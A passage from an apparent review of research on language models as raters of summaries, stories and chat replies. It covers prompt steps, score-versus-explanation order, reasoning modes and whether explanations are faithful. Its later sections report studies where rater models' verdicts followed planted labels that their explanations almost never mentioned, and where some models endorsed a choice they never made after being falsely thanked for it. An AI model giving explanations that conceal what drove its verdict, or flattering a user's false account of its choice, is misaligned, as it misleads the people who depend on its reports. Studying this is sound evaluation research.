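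Liu and colleagues call the list a chain of thought, a term that usually means reasoning about the case at hand. But the model writes the list before it receives any summary, so the list can't contain observations about a particular text and works more like a set of guidelines.

G-Eval also changes how the researchers read off the score. Instead of taking the one number the model writes, they weight each possible score $s_i$ by its probability:

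$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. It does this because a single digit, such as 3, often dominated the ratings, and because models wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Both problems produce ties between texts that differ slightly in quality. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so G-Eval estimated them from 20 sampled answers.

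The steps themselves helped GPT-4 only a little. On SummEval, the average Spearman correlation (Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks) was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. The gain was between 0.01 and 0.02 on each of the four criteria.

For ChatGPT, the effect was larger and varied more between criteria. When Chiang and Lee added the steps to the score-only prompt, $r$ rose from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence, from 0.328 to 0.370 for consistency and from 0.353 to 0.403 for relevance, but fell from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. All four changes were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference to three criteria. For groundedness, they lowered the pooled correlation from 0.358 to 0.311 but slightly raised the correlation within conversations.

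Chiang and Lee point out that the steps often just paraphrase the criterion, though the lists they print vary in how much they do this. The steps for coherence tell the model to find the article's main points and check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, which the definition of coherence does not mention. The steps for fluency amount to reading the summary, rating its fluency and giving the rating. It makes sense that a list with no new information would not help, but this doesn't explain why fluency ratings got worse.

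Newer tests of fixed steps have not found a general benefit either. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) compared 12 open models' scores with experts' scores on up to 1,400 human-written replies to hateful messages. One version of the prompt split each criterion into a series of questions, but the models could output only a score. Average agreement, measured with a form of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.013 with the questions and 0.022 without them. The differences between prompt versions were not significant.

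Those averages include large changes in both directions. On coherence, the questions raised kappa from 0.03 to 0.13 for Mixtral 8×7B and from 0.14 to 0.19 for OLMo 2 32B. For Qwen 2.5 72B, which had the highest kappa without them, kappa fell from 0.17 to zero because the model gave every reply the same score. All three of the largest models gave every reply the same score on three of the four criteria. Alali and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 and took the single most probable score, which G-Eval's weighting was meant to avoid. A model's probabilities may have differed between replies even when its most probable score stayed the same.

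Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt with long prompts that included a step-by-step procedure, score descriptions and more examples. With the long prompts, agreement with people (Krippendorff's alpha) stayed at about 0.96 for the sentiment of sentences and rose from 0.91 to 0.94 for toxicity. The long prompts added everything at once, so we can't tell whether the steps caused the gain. The models they tested also reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, so a written procedure has less to add.

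### Does the order matter?

Whether a model gives its score before or after its explanation can change the score a great deal. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) asked four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), running each prompt ten times. In one answer format, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 3.26 when the score came first and 5.34 when the reasons came first, although the reasons were similar. An older GPT-3.5 version's average rose from 4.66 to 5.78. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 was the exception, averaging 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first.

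The researchers had chosen dialogues with known faults, such as repetition and contradictions, so the harsher scores might well be more accurate, but they did not collect human ratings to check this. *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation* (Chu, Chen and Nakayama, 2024) describes the same effect, but it shares much of its text with the first paper, so the two aren't independent evidence.

The prompts contained special rules, such as giving more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed these rules and rated one set of dialogues again, the scores fell, and it mattered less whether the reasons came before or after the score. Writing the reasons first may therefore have led the models to apply the rules more fully.

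An explanation may also make a model follow bad instructions more closely. Chiang and Lee noticed that G-Eval's published prompt for fluency used a scale of 1 to 3, while the human raters had used a scale of 1 to 5 and different criteria. When the model explained its rating before giving it, this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human scores, so they wrote a new prompt.

Two other comparisons with human ratings gave opposite results. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024) had the small model Falcon-7B rate users' satisfaction with conversations from an Amazon dataset. Spearman's correlation with human ratings was 0.23 when the model gave its explanation first and 0.10 when it gave its score first. With the score first, the model rated almost every conversation unsatisfactory and recognized only 1% of the satisfactory ones,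 compared with 39% with the explanation first. However, the explanation-first prompt also listed four things to analyze, including the user's goal and feedback, and this list could have produced some or all of the gain.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) report the reverse in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. Their rater model, OLMo 2 32B, agreed better with human annotators when the score came before the explanation, but they give no figures for the comparison. Chiang and Lee's test is the best controlled of the three, because its two prompts differ in little besides the order. They found neither order consistently better.

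### Explanations narrow the spread of scores

A rater model's probabilities contain more information than the score it writes. Suppose a model puts 60% on a score of 3 and 40% on a 4 for one story, and 90% and 10% for another. The most probable score is 3 for both, so they tie, but the probability-weighted means are 3.4 and 3.1, which keeps the first story slightly ahead. If the model first writes an explanation that fits a 3, it may put 98% on a 3 for both stories, and the weighted mean can no longer distinguish them.

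Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect in four models. The models scored pairs of answers from two collections in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. On a scale of 1 to 9, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 when the model wrote one first. The spread was narrower with an explanation in every case they report.

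The next table shows how often the better answer got the higher score in RewardBench, one of the collections, with ties counting as half. The models rated each answer on its own. Each cell gives the percentage with an explanation, then without one.

| Rater model | Most probable score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 / 84.0 | 87.4 / 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 / 72.2 | 72.7 / 79.3 |
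| Mistral-7B | 60.4 / 62.7 | 63.8 / 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 / 66.0 | 64.6 / 75.2 |

Dropping the explanation improved accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the weighted mean, but by only 1.4 points with the most probable score, because that method ignores the spread. Nearly all of the improvement came from the three small models. Explanations made little difference for GPT-4o. On the other collection, MT-Bench, its accuracy with the weighted mean was 83.6% with explanations and 83.2% without.

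Explanations were more useful when a model had to pick the better of two answers without scoring them. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B chose correctly 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without one. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is harder for a small model, so the reasoning helps more than the lost spread hurts. When the model scored both answers in one prompt, it did well without explanations.

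*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a similar dependence on the strength of the model, though for consistency rather than agreement with people. Most models were less consistent when they gave verdicts without first writing an explanation. On difficult comparisons, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52% without one, while stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

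Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict Chiang and Lee's, but the two teams handled explanations differently. The total spread of explanation-first scores has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid e)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_e\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid e]\big)$$

A model's rating can remain uncertain after a given explanation, and it can also vary between explanations, since one might lead to a 3 and another to a 4. Wang and colleagues had each model write a single explanation, always choosing the most probable next token, so their weighted mean reflects only the uncertainty left after that explanation. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 answers, each with its own explanation, so their average also includes the variation between explanations.

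Chiang and Lee's temperature tests partly support this account. At a temperature of 0.3, where sampled explanations vary less, the average correlation for explanation-first on SummEval was 0.45, down from 0.52 at a temperature of 1. The score-only prompt with G-Eval's steps fell from 0.39 to 0.29. But score-first ratings barely changed (0.50 to 0.49), although a lower temperature narrows their spread too. The tests at 0.3 also used five answers per text instead of 20. Sampling several explanations is probably safer with explanation-first prompts, but no test here compared one explanation with 20 while keeping everything else the same.

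### Why explanations made almost no difference on HANNA

The wording of Chhun and colleagues' prompts may explain why they found so little effect, but this is an inference because they did not vary the form of the answer.

Their prompts ended in "Rating:", so their explanation prompt tested asking for the score before the explanation. Their baseline did not forbid other text, so in that respect it was closer to Chiang and Lee's free-text prompt than to the "scores ONLY" prompt, although ending in "Rating:" also encourages a bare number.

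The relevant comparison in Chiang and Lee's data is therefore between free text and score-first, where the average correlation rose by 0.06 on SummEval and fell by 0.01 on Topical-Chat. An effect that small would be easy to miss on HANNA, where noisy human ratings lower every text-level correlation. Chhun and colleagues' experiment has no counterpart to the much larger gain over score only, which was 0.15 on SummEval.

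The models may also have left out the explanations they were asked for. Chhun and colleagues report that 40% of the ratings from the guidelines prompt came without an explanation, even though the prompt explicitly asked for one. They give no such figure for the plain explanation prompt, but if the models skipped explanations there too, the two prompts differed less in practice than their wording suggests.

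Differences between the rater models are a weaker explanation, because both teams used ChatGPT, and on HANNA its text-level agreement hardly changed either. Chhun and colleagues' other three models were small open ones, whereas Chiang and Lee had left out open models after finding that Falcon-40B could not follow the rating instructions well. The type of text could still matter, since a story, unlike a summary, has no source article to check it against. Rerunning the HANNA prompts with "scores only" added to the baseline would help to separate these possibilities. If the form of the answer is the main reason, the baseline's correlations should fall below the explanation prompt's.

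## Do models that reason before answering rate better?

Reasoning helps a rater model most when there is something to check, such as a calculation, a piece of code or whether an answer does what the user asked. It adds little on easy comparisons between chat replies. Few tests cover summaries, creative writing and other matters of taste, and most of them showed no clear benefit. Controlled tests on human-rated stories are hard to find.

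### Built-in reasoning and requested explanations

Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of intermediate text before its answer, usually by training it on problems whose answers a program can check. The user doesn't have to ask for this text and often can't read all of it, since some providers hide it or show only a summary. A requested explanation, by contrast, is part of the answer and is usually a few sentences long.

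Built-in reasoning can affect the score in the same way as an explanation written first. A reasoning model can look for earlier hints about the lighthouse keeper's letter before it writes a number, even if the prompt asks for the explanation last. Asking such a model for an explanation should therefore help less, and the order of score and explanation should matter less. The gain Chiang and Lee found from replacing a "scores only" prompt may also be smaller with a reasoning model, because the ChatGPT model they tested could reason only in its written answer.

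It is less obvious that skill at solving problems carries over to rating. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that developers of open models typically train reasoning on problem solving and don't train rating directly. Hybrid models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can use them to test whether reasoning helps with rating without changing the model.

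### Qwen 3 with reasoning on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The models picked the better of two answers in RewardBench, and each pair was shown in both orders. With reasoning off, the researchers also tried adding seven worked examples, a rubric for each type of question, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the largest model.

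| Set-up | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Off, with seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Off, with rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| Off, with reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| Reasoning on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

Reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points, and the seven examples raised it by 4.5. Reasoning also needed less computation. It used 1.8 times as much as the baseline, while the examples, which the model had to reread for every verdict, used 8.2 times as much.

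Most of the gain came from two categories. Accuracy rose by 19 points in Reasoning, which consists of math and code, and by almost as much in Chat Hard. Many Chat Hard pairs can be settled by careful checking rather than taste, because they contrast a correct answer with a polished one that misreads the instruction or solves a slightly different task.

On ordinary chat, the gain was one point, partly because the model already chose correctly 95% of the time. The smallest model started at 64% on the same pairs and gained 19 points. In another test covering 23 language versions, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.9 points on average but nothing on chat.

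Safety was the only harder category where the rubric did better than reasoning. Its pairs test whether an answer properly refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. The right verdict depends on a policy whose details a model can't work out by thinking longer.

The 4-billion-parameter model probably wrote some explanation even with reasoning off, so the baseline may not have been a verdict alone. By the paper's estimates, the model's output on chat pairs in that mode took about 18% as much computation as reading the input, far more than a single letter needs.

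### When reasoning helps, is redundant or does harm

Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking for an explanation both with and without reasoning, though they asked for a "short" one when reasoning was off. They ran Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench, a collection of difficult problems. Reasoning still brought large gains in math and code, beyond any from the explanation. On safety and factual knowledge, the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes reduced accuracy. Larger models had less to gain because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

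Zhang and colleagues illustrate three patterns with individual cases:

- **Reasoning helps when the rater has to verify something.** One math problem required counting the factors of 7 in the numbers up to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, which makes eight. Without reasoning, the rater preferred the answer with the more detailed explanation, although that answer had miscounted 49. With reasoning, the rater did the count itself and chose correctly.
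- **Reasoning is redundant when the difference is plain.** One answer attributed the color of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The rater chose correctly in both modes.
- **Reasoning does harm when it brings in irrelevant considerations.** On a medical question about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork, the rater was right without reasoning. With reasoning, it considered which arm the examiner should test and why one pitch of fork is better than another, and then chose the wrong answer.

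In the last case, the reasoning rater also mistook a wrong option for the correct one, so it may simply have lacked the medical knowledge. The paper doesn't report how often each pattern occurred.

Jayarao and colleagues' data show more clearly how often reasoning hurts. In Chat Hard, the rater judged 22.5% of the pairs correctly only with reasoning and 4.0% correctly only without it. In ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7.

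If reasoning hurts accuracy on some pairs, a system that uses it selectively could do better than one that always uses it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to decide, from the question and the two answers, whether a pair needed reasoning. In a test with two related Llama models, one of which reasons, accuracy was 67.3% without reasoning, 79.9% with reasoning on every pair and 80.9% when the network chose. Using the network took about 70% as much computation as always reasoning, and since accuracy rose by only one point, the main benefit seems to be this saving. Qwen3-4B could not replace the network, because when the researchers had it decide whether it needed to reason, it chose reasoning for nearly every pair.

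Rating without reasoning can save many tokens. On three collections of answer pairs, Qwen3-4B used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens with reasoning as without. Jayarao and colleagues report a much lower figure of 1.8, but it includes reading the prompt, which is the same in both modes. Their estimates for the output alone rose by a factor of about four to seven with reasoning.

### Taking away the requested explanation

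If built-in reasoning serves the same purpose as a written explanation, a reasoning model should rate almost as well when the prompt forbids one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* allows a rough check, although it measures consistency and not agreement with people. Its 650 questions have six answers each, and 13 rater models compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. A consistent rater should prefer the same answer in both. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each of six raters failed to do so in the harder version of the test, where one model wrote all six answers.

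| Rater model | Explanation, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 41.3 | 64.9 |

Forbidding the explanation hardly affected the two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Of the other four models, two improved a great deal and two got much worse. On the easier version, however, inconsistency rose for both reasoning models, from 7.2% to 8.2% and from 11.5% to 14.2%, so the explanation wasn't entirely redundant.

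The study attributes the split to how capable each model is, but the results fit this explanation only loosely. GPT-4o mini, one of the least consistent raters, improved, while Qwen3-30B got much worse and the smaller Qwen3-4B stayed at about 39%.

### More reasoning, or less

For several current models, researchers can't compare ratings with and without reasoning. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) notes that the provider's programming interface has no setting to turn reasoning off for Claude Opus 5.5. Often researchers can choose only how much a model reasons, which seems to matter less than whether it reasons. In the consistency study, gpt-oss-120b was slightly more consistent at high reasoning effort than at low. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

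Reasoning settings are hard to compare across models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models judged moral scenarios with reasoning on and off. With it on, average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. If turning reasoning on doesn't change a model's ratings, that may only be because the model barely reasoned. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models may keep reasoning in their visible answers after a prompt tells them not to, in which case comparing the two modes would underestimate what reasoning contributes.

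Reasoning can also change how a model reads guidelines. *One Scale, Four Texts* examined published grading schemes with defects, such as a score that no description covers. Raters often repair such defects without saying so. When told to read the schemes literally, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made fewer repairs with reasoning than without it on 23 of 40 items, and more on one. This helps if the guidelines are meant to be applied exactly as written, but is a drawback if human annotators used common sense to fill the gaps.

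### Summaries, creative writing and other matters of taste

Reasoning models have done worse at rating summaries than related models that don't reason. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025) compared several pairs of related models on SummEval, the collection that Chiang and Lee used. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B all had higher average agreement with human scores than their reasoning counterparts. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average agreement only from 0.335 to 0.337. The paired models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about reasoning than testing one model with reasoning on and off.

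The largest relevant test for creative writing is *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from genres including fiction, poetry and scripts. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. Fourteen general-purpose models chose the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Models such as Claude 4 Opus with thinking did no better than those the paper calls standard. But the standard group includes DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which also reason, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

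The same paper nevertheless concludes that judging creative quality requires reasoning, because one model trained to reason before choosing between texts reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Two other models of this type reached only 56.8% and 62.5%, and the best model that scores texts directly reached 62.6%. The conclusion therefore rests largely on one model, whose success could come from other features of its training.

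*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off. The models scored answers to a broad mix of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. All but the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which often skipped the reasoning even when it was on, agreed better with the reference scores when they reasoned. This advantage became much smaller after the researchers trained the raters on similar scores. But the reference scores came from gpt-oss-120b running at high reasoning effort, so the reasoning raters may have agreed with it better because they worked in a similar way, not because they were closer to human opinion.

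The cleanest comparison with human taste comes from *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), in which three models rated the creativity of drawings and AI-generated pictures with reasoning on and off. Across the six comparisons, the effect of reasoning on agreement with people ranged from a gain of 0.012 to a loss of 0.075.

Recent work on stories has mostly tested reasoning in the model that writes them. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a rater model almost always preferred the story by the reasoning model, while human readers were split about evenly. This result doesn't show whether the rater would have agreed more with those readers if it had reasoned more or less.

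Two things might explain why reasoning helps less with judgments of taste. No intermediate step can establish how engaging a story is, so a longer chain of reasoning may only elaborate on a first impression. Reasoning may also narrow the spread of a model's score probabilities, as Wang and colleagues found for written explanations, which would hide small differences between texts. None of these studies tested either possibility.

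Some criteria for stories do involve checking, though. HANNA's guidelines for surprise require clues, and those for complexity list features. Chhun and colleagues' models had to give a number before they could write out any such check, whereas a reasoning model could look for the clues or count the features first. If reasoning is useful because it allows checking, it should help more on these two criteria than on empathy or engagement, and more with the guidelines than without them. Researchers could test this by running one hybrid model on HANNA with and without reasoning. Complexity would be the better criterion to test, because the human scores for surprise are so noisy that even a real improvement would be hard to detect.

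## Do the explanations support the ratings?

Rater models usually write fluent explanations, many of which refer to real details of the text, but the explanations don't reliably show what produced the score. In controlled tests, false labels on stories changed the models' verdicts, but the models almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the actual reasons for the score. An explanation can be clear and true without being faithful. Suppose a model gives the lighthouse story a 2 for surprise and writes that the opening lines give the ending away. A reader can easily understand that claim and check it against the story. But even if the claim is true, the score may have come from something else, such as the story's plain style, and nobody can rule that out just by reading the explanation.

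### What crowd workers found in Beluga's explanations

Chhun and colleagues had three crowd workers look for five kinds of error in each of 100 explanations that Beluga wrote under the guidelines prompt, which gave 1,500 judgments. The last column shows how well the workers agreed, measured by Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Error | Meaning | Share | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
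| Poor syntax | Ungrammatical or badly worded | 2% | 0.97 |
| Incoherence | Contradicts itself or makes no sense | 11% | 0.81 |
| Wrong guideline | Doesn't follow the guidelines | 13% | 0.90 |
| Superfluous text | Repeats itself or contains stray text | 20% | 0.66 |
| Unsubstantiated claims | Doesn't point to the story for support | 31% | 0.60 |

The writing in the explanations was nearly faultless, but almost a third of them lacked support from the story. Workers agreed on this error less than on any other. These figures exclude the 40% of ratings under this prompt that came without an explanation. If the sample is typical, only about 41% of all the ratings (69% of the remaining 60%) had an explanation that backed up its claims.

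None of the five categories is specifically for false statements about the story, so an explanation that got the ending wrong could have passed. The researchers also expected workers to spend only about a minute on each explanation, which leaves little time to check it against a story of several hundred words.

The team also tested whether Beluga wrote different explanations for different criteria. They converted its explanations for the human-written stories into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and plotted them. Explanations for the same criterion mostly clustered together. A keyword extractor found fitting phrases for each criterion, such as "completely obvious" for surprise and "intricate plot" for complexity. But the prompt names the criterion and the guidelines contain both phrases, so a model could do well on these tests by repeating its instructions.

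These checks therefore don't rule out that the score mainly reflects the quality of the prose, even when the explanation discusses surprise. Chhun and colleagues, who suspect this, compare rating to fast, intuitive thinking and explaining to slow, deliberate thinking, which they suspect the models are worse at. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. One could test this directly by making a story's sentences clumsier without changing its plot. If the score measures surprise, it should stay the same.

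### Do readers agree with the reasons?

The English teachers in Chiang and Lee's study were more positive about ChatGPT. Chiang and Lee showed them its answers on four stories without saying that the answers came from an AI. The teachers mostly agreed with the ratings and found the reasons sensible. ChatGPT also cited sentences from the stories to support its ratings. One teacher rejected a grammaticality rating because ChatGPT had counted punctuation errors, which she did not consider grammar errors.

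Four stories are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT's reasons were wrong. The teachers may also have found the reasons persuasive simply because they read them. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible answers were. They rated a wrong answer higher when they read a model's argument for it and lower when they read one against it. It would be safer to have teachers write down their own reasons before they see the model's.

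Another model may not be able to check the reasons reliably. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models judge whether explanations of denied requests gave correct reasons. The models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and their scores distinguished accurate explanations from inaccurate ones barely better than chance.

### Reviews of long stories

Explanations matter even more when the output is a full review. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, trained models to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words on 14 criteria from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, including pacing, originality and character development. Each review gave a score from 1 to 10 and a comment for every criterion. Two larger models, rather than people, reviewed each of 263,911 stories, and a third merged their comments into the reviews used for training.

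The researchers had another model check a sample of 700 comments on 50 stories. It classed 91% of one reviewer's comments and 83% of the other's as consistent with the story, but only 73% of the merged comments. It classed 98% of the merged comments as specific to the story, so a comment can name scenes and characters and still be wrong about them. The two reviewers' scores agreed poorly (ICC 0.21), so reviewers can describe a story accurately and still score it very differently.

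The researchers then trained two versions of each of three small models. One version learned to write only the merged review, while the other learned to write the two original reviews first, as reasoning, and then the merged one. The versions without reasoning completed practically every report, but those with reasoning completed only 85.9% to 90.9%. In 88.6% of the failures, the model fell into a loop and never reached the report. One model repeated 703 times a remark about how the story started.

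Such repetition was extremely rare in the training data, so the loops were not copied from there. About 96% of them occurred on three of the 14 criteria. Pacing had the most, and the reviewers' instructions for that criterion had asked for a list of scenes. On 200 stories, making the sampling more random by raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the share with loops from 14.5% to 4.5%, but the scores then matched the training scores slightly less well.

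The reasoning was useful when the model finished it. On 4,350 stories that one model could review both with and without reasoning, writing the reasoning raised its agreement with the training scores by 0.042 (weighted kappa). The reasoning therefore influenced the model's ratings. But because the training scores came from other models, it is unclear from this study whether the reasoning brought the model's ratings closer to human opinion.

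### Changing the label but not the story

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* points out that earlier studies of rater models' explanations had not tested whether the explanations were faithful. Newer studies test this by changing something irrelevant while keeping the texts the same. If the verdict changes, the researchers know why and can check whether the explanation mentions the cause.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six rater models 100 pairs of texts from LitBench, a creative-writing collection. They added a false label to each text, for example dating one to 2025 and the other to 1950, and then swapped the labels. The models chose the text they judged better and gave a short reason. In the table, "shift" is how many percentage points more often a model chose a text when it had the favored label, and "mentions" is the percentage of reasons that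 referred to the label.

| Rater model | 2025 over 1950: shift | Mentions | Educated over uneducated author: shift | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Across all label types, the average shift was about 23 points, and about 2% of the explanations mentioned the label. If a verdict follows the label when the labels are swapped, the label determined the verdict both times, so faithful explanations should have mentioned it at least 23% of the time. On factual questions, the average shift was 18 points, and 10% of the explanations mentioned the label.

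Counting mentions is an imperfect test, however. On the factual questions, Gemma and Qwen3 mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their reasons, although it barely affected their choices. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a "1950" label might make a model more sensitive to dated phrasing. A reason that criticized the phrasing would then be incomplete but not invented, though readers would not learn from it that the label had mattered.

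The models in this experiment also gave their verdicts before their reasons. Writing down evidence first might make explanations less sensitive to irrelevant cues. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five small models that compared two versions of the same summary, one padded with redundant text. When the models gave a verdict with a brief explanation, 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that favored the padding. Listing criteria to consider raised the share to between 48% and 70%. When the models had to quote evidence first and then score using only that evidence, the share fell to between 15% and 26%.

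The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In a related test with two equivalent summaries and no labels, the evidence-first models rated 82% to 94% of the pairs as ties, while the models that gave direct verdicts rated almost none as ties. A model that rates most pairs as ties has fewer preferences that irrelevant cues could influence. The researchers also report no confidence intervals.

### Explaining a verdict the model did not give

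A model can also write convincing reasons for a choice it never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen models choose the better of two chatbot replies and explain why, then thanked them for choosing the other reply and asked what made it better. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused and clear after being told it had preferred that reply.

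Some models seem to have caught the false choice by checking their own earlier explanations. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 51.7% of the time when its first answer contained only the choice, up from 1.5% when the answer also included an explanation. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, while six still caught nearly every false choice. These results show that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict, though they don't show that the original explanations were false.

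Human explanations are not reliably faithful either. In 200 trials with 50 annotators, Wu secretly swapped the reply the annotator had chosen, and the annotators failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One annotator praised the swapped-in reply for its accuracy, although it contained factual errors.

### An explanation can match the score without being faithful

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model judge medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria and explain its verdicts, and had another model check whether the explanations supported those verdicts. In seven of eight settings, explanations matched their verdicts better when the model gave the verdict before the explanation. Explanations also matched true-or-false verdicts better than scores from 0 to 10 in seven of eight settings, perhaps because the same comment can fit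 a 6 or a 7.

An explanation written after the verdict may match it simply because the model wrote it to fit. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that when the prompt asked for the explanation first, the rater model had already committed to a verdict in its written reasoning before stating it. Such explanations are more likely to be faithful, although a misleading label could still have influenced the reasoning.

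### What explanations are still good for

Even an unfaithful explanation can show that a model misread the text. If the model wrongly writes that the lighthouse keeper's letter came from her brother, a researcher has good reason to distrust the score. An explanation can also show that the model understands the criterion differently, as with ChatGPT and punctuation errors, and researchers could then address the difference in the guidelines.

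Sometimes an explanation contains a correct observation that the score doesn't reflect. In two cases from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares expert and model grading of students' math solutions, the model's explanation identified the student's key error, but its score was too high. Someone who read the explanation could have corrected the score. But reading explanations won't catch most mistakes. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which examined models that rate outputs involving images, checking the explanations revealed only slightly more of the known errors than the scores alone, so an output can have faults even if the explanation mentions none.

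A rater's comments can also help improve a text. In all eight of Zhang and colleagues' tests, one round of feedback raised the average score of revised answers, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Some of this gain may have come from the scoring criteria, which the rater used to choose its advice but the writing model had not seen.

Explanations can also suggest what to test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), reading a model's explanations helped other models predict its answers to altered questions. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as reasoning written before it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) relies on experiments that edit the prompt and measure whether the behavior changes, rather than treating explanations as established fact.

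The same approach works for stories. Suppose a model's explanation for giving the lighthouse story a 5 for surprise is that the letter is in the keeper's own handwriting. A researcher can remove that detail and have the model rate the story again several times, then do the same with an unimportant detail for comparison. If only the first change lowers the score, the explanation was probably right about what mattered. However, even a drastic edit may not change a rating. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 493 pairs of replies, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it, and the rater reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of them. A small model wrote the replies, though, so some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

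## Does giving the model the annotators' guidelines help?

Guidelines help most when they give information that the criterion's name doesn't, such as an unusual definition or what the numbers on the scale mean. When the name is already clear, they add little, and long guidelines sometimes make ratings worse. Guidelines can also make a model's ratings much lower or higher without changing how it ranks texts, which is one reason tests of guidelines have led to opposite conclusions.

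### What guidelines add to a prompt

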